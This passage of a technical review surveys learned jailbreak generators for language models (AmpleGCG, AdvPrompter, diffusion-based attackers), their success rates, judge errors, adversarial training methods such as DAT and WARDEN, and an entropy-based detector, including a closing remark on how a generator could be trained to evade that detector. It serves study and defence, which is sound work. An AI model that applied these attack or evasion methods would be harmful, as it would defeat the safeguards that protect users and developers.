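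GCG adds to the original request, whereas the diffusion model may replace the whole prompt, so the two attacks don't solve quite the same problem. The diffusion model was less successful when it had to keep a fixed beginning. Its ability to work backwards is also fragile, since diffusion models that had undergone instruction training, which teaches a model to answer questions, were poor attackers. The researchers therefore suggest that developers release only the instruction-trained versions.

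### One sample or a hundred

Rajput and Subramanyam give the clearest figures on how a generator compares with optimising each input. Their generator, a small variational autoencoder, does not take the request as input and produces texts meant to work with any request. On Llama 2 13B, GCG took 367 seconds per request to find one text. AmpleGCG-Plus, the successor to AmpleGCG, took 3.46 seconds to generate 100, and the new generator took 0.041 seconds. The new generator succeeded on 96% of requests with 100 samples but on 5% with one, compared with 22% for GCG's single text.

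GCG had an advantage in this comparison because it searched on Llama 2 13B itself, whereas the generator had learned from texts made for three other models. The next table shows how the generator's success grew with the number of samples. The last column shows the success expected if every sample had an independent 5% chance of working on every request.

| Samples per request | Measured success | Expected at 5% per sample |
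|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns stay close up to 25 samples and then diverge, which suggests that some requests are harder than others. Even so, no large group of requests is immune to the attack, whereas DTA kept failing on some pictures. At 5% per sample, about five samples match GCG's single text.

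The 96% success rate depends on trying many texts, each of which is unlikely to work. This matters little to an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a useful answer, but a provider can notice the many refusals that typically come before a success. If the provider suspended accounts after ten refusals, the success rate would fall to roughly 40%.

The speed matters less than the published times suggest, because they cover only generating the texts. The target must also answer each text, and the judge must assess each answer. If that takes one second of computing per attempt, 100 attempts take about 103 seconds with AmpleGCG-Plus and 100 with the new generator, so generating the texts 85 times faster saves only 3% of the total time. GCG takes 368 seconds with its one attempt, so the learned generators are still faster, but by a factor of less than four.

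Rajput and Subramanyam also ran the test that was missing for DTA, sending GPT-4o 100 texts drawn at random from the generator's training examples instead of generated ones. The training texts succeeded on 32% of requests and the generated ones on 45%. With 100 requests, a gap of 13 points could just about be chance. Even a real gap wouldn't prove Rajput and Subramanyam's conclusion that the generator invented better attacks, because a generator that repeated the stronger training texts more often would also beat a uniform draw.

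### How a judge's errors add up

Best-of-N counting gives a judge that is occasionally wrong N chances to label a harmless response harmful. If the target never complies and the judge wrongly flags each response with independent probability f, the expected reported success rate is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Attempts per request | Judge wrong 0.1% of the time | Judge wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
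| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | nearly 100% |

Overlooking successes matters much less than counting failures as successes. If a generator succeeds 5% of the time and the judge overlooks a fifth of the successes, best-of-100 success falls only from 99.4% to 98.3%, because the judge can miss one success and still catch a later one. More attempts therefore raise the reported rate whichever way the judge errs.

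In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, since it tends to misread the same kinds of response repeatedly, but they are large enough to matter. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) counted an attack as successful only if two judges agreed, which lowered AmpleGCG's success rate with 100 samples from 93% to 81%. With 400 samples the rate fell only from 99% to 93%, partly because each request had more chances to produce a response that satisfied both judges. On a second set of requests, Rajput and Subramanyam's generator had a success rate of 85% according to one judge and 97% according to another.

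The danger is greatest for well-defended models, where true successes are rare. The diffusion attack reached 88% on the most robust version of Llama 3, but a judge with a 0.1% error rate would report about the same figure after 2,000 attempts on a model that never complied. Judge error is unlikely to be the full explanation, because another attack that relies on repeated random attempts scored only 2% with the same judge, and results from a second judge supported the paper's main conclusions. However, a judge that handles plain refusals well could still misread evasive answers, and the diffusion attack may produce more of those.

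Checking by hand takes little work after the selection, because someone only has to read one supposedly harmful response per request, as Liao and Sun did for the GPT models. Human readers also notice differences that are lost in a yes-or-no judgement. Four researchers rated the relevance of 40 responses that the automatic judge had already accepted. On a scale of 1 to 5, Rajput and Subramanyam's generator scored 4.62 and AmpleGCG-Plus scored 3.62, although both attacks had a success rate of 100% on that target.

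### Weaknesses that models share

Adversarial texts learned from a few models often work on others. Rajput and Subramanyam tested their generator only on models that had not supplied its training examples. With 100 samples, it succeeded on every request to three more recent open models, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. Kwon and colleagues trained their generator against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it also fooled gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They give the success rate as 0.51%, but it must be 51%, because they also report 90 distinct successes in 1,024 attempts, which would be impossible at the lower rate.

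*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* attributes such transfer to shared training data. If all language models approximate the same distribution of text, a prompt that usually precedes a harmful response should tend to produce one in any of them. This resembles Liu and colleagues' explanation for DTA, and it has some support, since of three diffusion models, those trained on more text attacked the hardest targets more successfully. But safety training deliberately moves a model away from that distribution on harmful requests. The paper responds that an attack needs only some of the sampled prompts to still work. That is true, but how many still work then has to be measured for each target, because shared data no longer predicts it.

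Lee and colleagues mention similar safety training as another possible cause, and the results for closed models suggest that both data and safety training contribute. AmpleGCG's success rate was 99% on a version of GPT-3.5 but no more than 12% on GPT-4. Using more source models also raised AmpleGCG-Plus's success rate on GPT-4o, from 1% of requests when it had learned from Llama 2 alone to 22% when its examples also came from other models. A defence can remove most of the overlap, at least for one generator. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 10 of 520 requests, with 200 samples each, against a version of Llama 2 that disrupts its own processing when a harmful answer begins to form.

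### Few sources, older targets and stale distributions

Training examples still come from a small variety of sources. Three quarters of Rajput and Subramanyam's came from a single model, and they describe their results as a lower limit on what the approach could find. Many of the highest rates are for older targets, such as GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama 2, all from 2022 or 2023. The newest targets, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3.1, date from 2025, so even the 2026 papers do not directly measure how well learned distributions work on that year's models.

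A learned distribution captures a model's weaknesses at the time the generator was trained, and a developer can later remove them. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse their generator's attacks, the generator's success rate fell from 92.6% to 0.75%. But not every model update reduces an attack's success rate. With 200 samples, AmpleGCG succeeded on 74% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and on 92% of requests to the January 2024 version.

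Updating a generator for a new target model can take much less time than building it. Lee and colleagues kept the texts from their two-day first stage, rescored them on a new target and repeated only the short second stage, which clearly raised success on five other models. This works as long as some of the old texts still succeed against the new model. Otherwise, the first stage has to be repeated.

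## 2017 to 2026: learned attackers in training and testing robust models

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used to harden their networks, needs new adversarial examples for every batch, because examples that fooled the model before its last update may no longer fool it. Training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images requires five million adversarial examples. Generating each one with ten steps of PGD adds 50 million forward and backward passes to ordinary training. Few attackers need that many examples, so defenders should gain the most from a learned map that generates them with little computation. But the map has to be trained continually as well, because the model changes with every update.

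### A generator inside the training loop

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The defender chooses the classifier's weights θ to keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation δ of each picture. Replacing the inner search with a generator g, which has weights φ of its own, gives

min over θ, max over φ, of E[ L(f_θ(x + g_φ(x)), y) ], with every perturbation g_φ(x) within the budget.

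The two networks take turns. One update makes the generator's perturbations more harmful, and the next makes the classifier better at resisting them.

*Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) was an early attempt to train a classifier against a learned attacker. Its generator receives the gradient of the true class's probability instead of the picture, and turns it into a perturbation. A penalty keeps the perturbation small, and the classifier's training gives equal weight to clean and altered pictures. The main benefit was higher accuracy on clean pictures, which rose from 77.5% to 80.3% for a small CIFAR-10 network, compared with 78.1% for training on FGSM examples. The network also resisted single-step attacks better than one trained with FGSM. However, the paper tested no multi-step attacks, and resistance to single-step attacks is weak evidence of resistance to PGD.

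Training with the generator also took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), because it requires the same gradient as FGSM and then the generator's own forward and backward passes.

PGD is a competing method that needs more computation. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a large CIFAR-10 classifier with three kinds of generator. The first receives only the picture, like most of the learned maps described so far. The second also receives the current gradient of the loss. The third applies the second generator twice and recomputes the gradient in between. The table gives their results for a budget of about 8 out of 255, with accuracy under attack in the last two columns.

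| Source of training examples | Time per epoch | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,311 s | 87.3% | 47.0% | not reported |
| Generator, picture only | 294 s | 94.5% | 0.01% | not reported |
| Generator, picture and gradient | 618 s | 85.8% | 51.2% | 47.7% |
| The same generator, two steps | 805 s | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% |

Over 100 epochs, adversarial training takes about 22 hours with the two-step generator and about 36 hours with PGD, while ordinary training takes about 3 hours (107 seconds per epoch). The 22 hours include training the generator, which most published timings for learned attacks leave out.

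The accuracies for PGD training on CIFAR-10 come from an earlier publication, so part of the difference may be due to other training settings. On CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves, the two-step generator had the same 7.3-point lead under 20 steps of PGD. Under 100 steps, its accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 22.1% for PGD training. Its clean accuracy was less than two points lower.

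Training against the generator that receives only the image took by far the least computation, but the resulting classifier had no robustness. This generator's only information about the classifier is stored in its own weights, which are always slightly out of date because the classifier keeps changing. The other two generators also receive the gradient, which shows where the classifier is weak at that moment. They succeed because they are learned update rules for a short search rather than maps that replace it.

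*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) trains a recurrent network to choose the steps of the attack. It reports 54.1% robust accuracy for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, 1.4 points higher than the other methods it tested.

### Resistance to one generator

The picture-only generator fails because no learned map can raise the average loss more than a perfect search on each input. Adversarial training with a generator therefore minimises a lower bound on the loss under a perfect search, and reducing that bound does not guarantee that the loss itself falls.

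Suppose a picture has two weak directions, each of which raises the loss to 3, and the generator has learned only the first. The classifier can reduce its training loss almost to zero by correcting that weakness, while a search that tries the second direction still reaches 3. Training can therefore widen the amortisation gap, because the classifier's loss falls whether it becomes robust or only becomes hard for this generator to attack. Training with PGD has the same problem in principle, but PGD searches again from each picture with the current gradient, so the classifier has fewer ways to lower its loss without becoming robust.

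Once the classifier has lost the first weakness, the generator can switch to the second, but the classifier may then become vulnerable to the first again. Jiang and colleagues describe such cycles as a general danger when the inner problem is solved poorly.

One remedy is to train against many perturbations of each picture at once. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the single worst perturbation with a probability distribution over perturbations. Maximising the average loss alone would put all the probability on the worst one, so they add a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads:

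max over p of E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ] + λ · H(p), with δ drawn from p.

If there were only two possible perturbations, with losses of 2.0 and 1.8, the best p would give each a probability proportional to exp(L/λ). With λ = 0.1, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. With λ = 0.5, they are 60% and 40%, so the classifier trains more often on the second perturbation.

Fitting a separate distribution to each picture makes training take about k times as long as with PGD if each gradient step averages over k samples. Dong and colleagues therefore also train a network that takes a picture and outputs the mean and spread of its distribution, and another that turns the picture and random noise directly into a perturbation. When they attacked an ordinary network, separately fitted distributions gave more varied samples than PGD from random starting points, and the two attacks were about equally strong. Samples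 for the same picture were on average 1.95 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD.

It is less clear how much this helps the trained classifier. Dong and colleagues report better robustness than leading methods. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) consider the accuracy of Dong's classifier inferior to the best published results but more consistent across attacks. They review generator-based training and find that every earlier method gave up either robustness or accuracy on clean pictures. Their own generator turns random noise into perturbations without using the picture as input. It learns to move the classifier's internal features as far as possible from those of clean pictures. They report robustness comparable with that of other methods and better accuracy on clean pictures.

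### Sampling new prompts for language models

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from a different failure, in which an adversarially trained language model may refuse a carefully optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. They distinguish two sources of error: an inner search too weak to find the worst perturbation of each training prompt, and a set of prompts so small that it leaves out whole regions of ordinary language. Most earlier work addressed only the first.

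Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses both:

1. Take a harmful response from a training collection and use a diffusion language model to sample 1,000 prompts that could plausibly have led to it.
2. Try the prompts on the target model, let a judge score the answers, and keep the 16 most effective. For 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, this gives 1,600 prompts.
3. During training, search for a perturbation of each prompt's word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, that makes the harmful response more likely and a refusal less likely.
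4. Update the model to do the opposite, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary prompts.

The perturbed vectors needn't correspond to real words, so the third step can use gradients instead of the slow search over tokens. The generator stays fixed, and no second network has to be updated as the target changes.

The next table gives attack success rates against Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. BoN resubmits randomly altered versions of a request, and the diffusion attack samples prompts as DAT's first step does. A request counts under "any attack" if at least one of these three attacks, a fourth that uses a language model to rewrite requests, or plain repetition succeeds. The last column shows how often the model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both perturbed vectors and optimised texts.

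| Training | GCG | BoN | Diffusion attack | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed vectors only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Diffusion prompts alone leave the model open to BoN, and perturbed vectors alone leave it open to the diffusion attack. On Qwen2.5 14B, combining them reduced the success rate of any attack to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT, but the share of harmless questions answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%.

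The size of DAT's lead depends on the diffusion attack, which uses the same kind of sampling as DAT's training. Against DAT on Llama 3, the other four attacks succeeded on 8, 8, 0 and 2 of the 100 requests, so at least one of them succeeded on between 8 and 18 requests. For MixAT, the range is 4 to 10. Without the diffusion attack, DAT would have no advantage over MixAT on Llama 3 and would be roughly level with it on Qwen.

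The test mainly shows resistance to the generator used in training. Its five attacks leave out past-tense rewording and translation, the two failures that motivated the method. The test still isn't circular, because its requests come from a different collection and the older defences fail to stop the diffusion attack.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the diffusion model's prompts are within an average total variation distance ε of the true distribution of prompts for each harmful response, and the loss never exceeds M in size, then the average worst-case losses under the two distributions differ by at most 2Mε. This bound has the same difficulty as Rajput and Subramanyam's, because nobody can measure that distance for long texts. The theorem also doesn't describe the distribution DAT trains on, which is the most effective 1.6% of samples.

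Robustness depended heavily on that selection. Among models that answered harmless questions equally often, one trained on the best 16 prompts for each behaviour resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, and one trained on the worst 16 resisted it on 39%. A model trained on a single good prompt for each behaviour resisted it on 46%.

### Reweighting existing examples

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), leaves the examples as they are and changes how much each one counts. Their method, WARDEN, gives a training example with loss Lᵢ a weight proportional to

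exp(Lᵢ / τ).

For three examples with losses of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67% if τ is 1, but 30%, 33% and 37% if τ is 10. Dong and colleagues' entropy reward leads to the same formula, but they use it to spread probability over perturbations of one picture, whereas WARDEN uses it to divide weight among training examples.

The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation. WARDEN trains for the worst distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the training data. Unlike the Wasserstein neighbourhoods in the theory of learned maps, a KL neighbourhood doesn't allow probability to move to new inputs, because the divergence becomes infinite if a distribution includes an example that the training data lack. WARDEN can therefore give more weight to the hardest training examples, but it cannot generate new ones, such as the past-tense version of a request. Zhang and colleagues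 acknowledge that it guarantees nothing against substantially different attacks.

WARDEN is added to existing training methods, and it helped most where those methods had left many weaknesses. On Mistral 7B, adding it to a method called CAPO reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, with little effect on harmless queries. This version of WARDEN recalculates τ for each batch. With a fixed τ, the success rate was as high as 53.6%, worse than without reweighting.

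On Zephyr 7B, the same addition cut the success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple, harmless queries answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. A model that refuses about half of such queries will refuse more attacks too. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain because the tests used only 40 harmful requests. A drop from 1.25% to 0% is a difference of two successes in 160 pairs of attack and request.

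These results also show how much a robustness figure depends on the attacks used to measure it. In WARDEN's tests, an average of 3.1% of attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B trained with MixAT. In DAT's tests, which included the diffusion attack, 77% succeeded against a closely related version of MixAT.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the model they want to harden. The attacker writes an attack, a judge scores what the target does in response, and training makes high-scoring attacks more likely. The developer then trains the target to resist the successful attacks and trains the attacker again against the new version.

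This procedure needs no gradients from the target, and the judge can score a whole series of actions as easily as a single answer. It could check, for instance, whether an AI agent read a hostile web page and then forwarded someone's private email. Gradient searches such as GCG are hard to apply to such agents because the outcome depends on many steps and on software outside the model.

Attackers trained with reinforcement learning can produce an even narrower range of attacks than other generators. In the GFlowNet experiments, for example, the ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker wrote almost the same text each time. Hardening a model against such an attacker would fix only one weakness. Rewarding diversity, or running several rounds with newly initialised attackers, should produce more varied attacks.

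Kwon and colleagues' generator almost always failed once its target had been trained to refuse its attacks, but this shows only that the target resisted the generator it was trained against. Finding out how many other weaknesses remained would require a newly trained attacker or a separate search.

### What a failed learned attack shows

A successful adversarial example is valid evidence that a model isn't robust, even if the generator that produced it was badly trained, out of date or built for another model. The tester only needs to check that it meets the definition of an adversarial example. For text, someone also has to confirm that the response is harmful, because judges make mistakes.

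Failure is much harder to interpret. If a share v of inputs have an adversarial version within the budget and the map finds one for a share s of those, its success rate is v · s. A rate of 10% could mean that 10% of inputs are vulnerable and the map succeeds on all of them, or that 50% are vulnerable and it succeeds on a fifth of them. The tester can estimate s on one model by comparing the map with a strong search, but the estimate may not hold for the next model. Hardening can lower s far more than v, as in the 2026 transfer benchmark, where the best generator barely affected a hardened model that other attacks fooled about half the time.

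Even a very large number of random perturbations can miss weaknesses that PGD finds. Jiang and colleagues tested a classifier trained with a generator that takes both the image and the gradient as input. They tried 100,000 random perturbations on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a billion in all, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 82.7%. A hundred steps of PGD reduced it to 47.7%.

The learned attackers from the same experiments were much better tests. The generator that took both the image and the gradient as input reduced its classifier's accuracy to 49.7%, two points above PGD's result, and the two-step version came within 0.6 points of PGD on its classifier. Both had trained alongside the classifiers they attacked and received current gradients, advantages that a ready-made generator lacks.

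A map can still save computation as a first filter before PGD. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit of computation and a backward pass as 2, running a 40-step PGD attack on 10,000 pictures takes 1.2 million units. Running a trained generator on them and checking its outputs takes about 20,000. If the generator fools the model on 70% of the pictures, PGD needs to run only on the other 3,000, and the total falls to 380,000 units. If it fools the model on 5%, the total is 1.16 million, a saving of about 3%. Screening therefore helps with weak models but very little with robust ones, whose tests also take the most computation.

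A learned map is better suited to regression testing, which checks whether an update has brought back an old fault. Given the same inputs and random noise, a fixed generator produces an identical test for every version of a model in seconds. A rise in the generator's success rate is a clear warning. AmpleGCG's rate, for example, rose between two versions of GPT-3.5. If the rate falls, the result is ambiguous, because the update may have removed the weakness or only shifted it to inputs the generator doesn't produce.

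A generator that samples widely can show the different ways a model fails, which a search for the single worst input doesn't reveal. Developers can count successful attacks by type of harm or by wrong label to see where to add training data. A category with no successful attacks is weak evidence of robustness, since the generator may never have learned that kind of attack.

Any claim that a model is robust needs to be tested with a per-example attack, such as AutoAttack for image classifiers, on the inputs that survive the generator's attack. The per-example attack should preferably be designed for the defence in question. This test is most important when the model was trained on the generator's outputs.

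### Detecting learned attacks

If an attack leaves a recognisable trace, a defender may be able to detect it instead of making the model resist it. Early optimised texts were gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring perplexity, or how improbable the text is under a language model. Generators such as AdvPrompter are trained to write natural text, partly to avoid such filters.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change within the prompt instead. At each token, they measure the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one, which is high when many continuations seem plausible. They express it as a deviation Zₜ from the typical value in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions, and add up the deviations:

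Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

An alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and five tokens have deviations of 0.5, −1, 1, 1.5 and 0.8. W is then 0.5, 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.3, so the alarm sounds at the fifth token. W was last zero at the second token, which suggests that the added text begins at the third. W keeps growing during a sustained rise in entropy but falls back after a brief jump.

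The test set contained 1,012 attacks, 312 from AdvPrompter and the rest from four search methods. It also contained an equal number of harmless prompts, chosen to have similar perplexity to the more fluent attacks. As intended, this made perplexity over the whole prompt useless for detecting attacks, with AUROCs between 46% and 51% on six language models. The new detector reached AUROCs of 82% to 91%.

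Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best perplexity filter that examines short stretches of text. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67 on this balanced set, so the improvement is useful but modest.

On Llama 2 7B, the published figures imply that the detector catches about 85% of attacks and also flags about 22% of harmless prompts. If 4% of prompts were attacks, roughly one in seven flagged prompts would be an attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore suggest using the detector to decide which prompts a slower safety model should examine. In a simulated stream of 17,297 mostly harmless prompts, this avoided up to 42% of calls to the safety model without reducing the combined F1 score.

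Learned attacks thus leave some trace, but the main results don't give a separate detection rate for AdvPrompter. Its texts and those of AutoDAN, a search that also aims for fluency, raise W more slowly and less consistently than GCG's. The standard version of Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector also lost its advantage over the perplexity filter when they tested it on a family of attacks they had left out when setting the threshold.

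The method is designed to detect text added to the end of a request, not entire prompts written by a diffusion model. An attacker who knows about the detector could also add a penalty for rising entropy to a generator's training loss, much as AdvPrompter's loss penalises unnatural text. The generator would have to learn to meet this condition only once, whereas a search would have to meet it again for every request.
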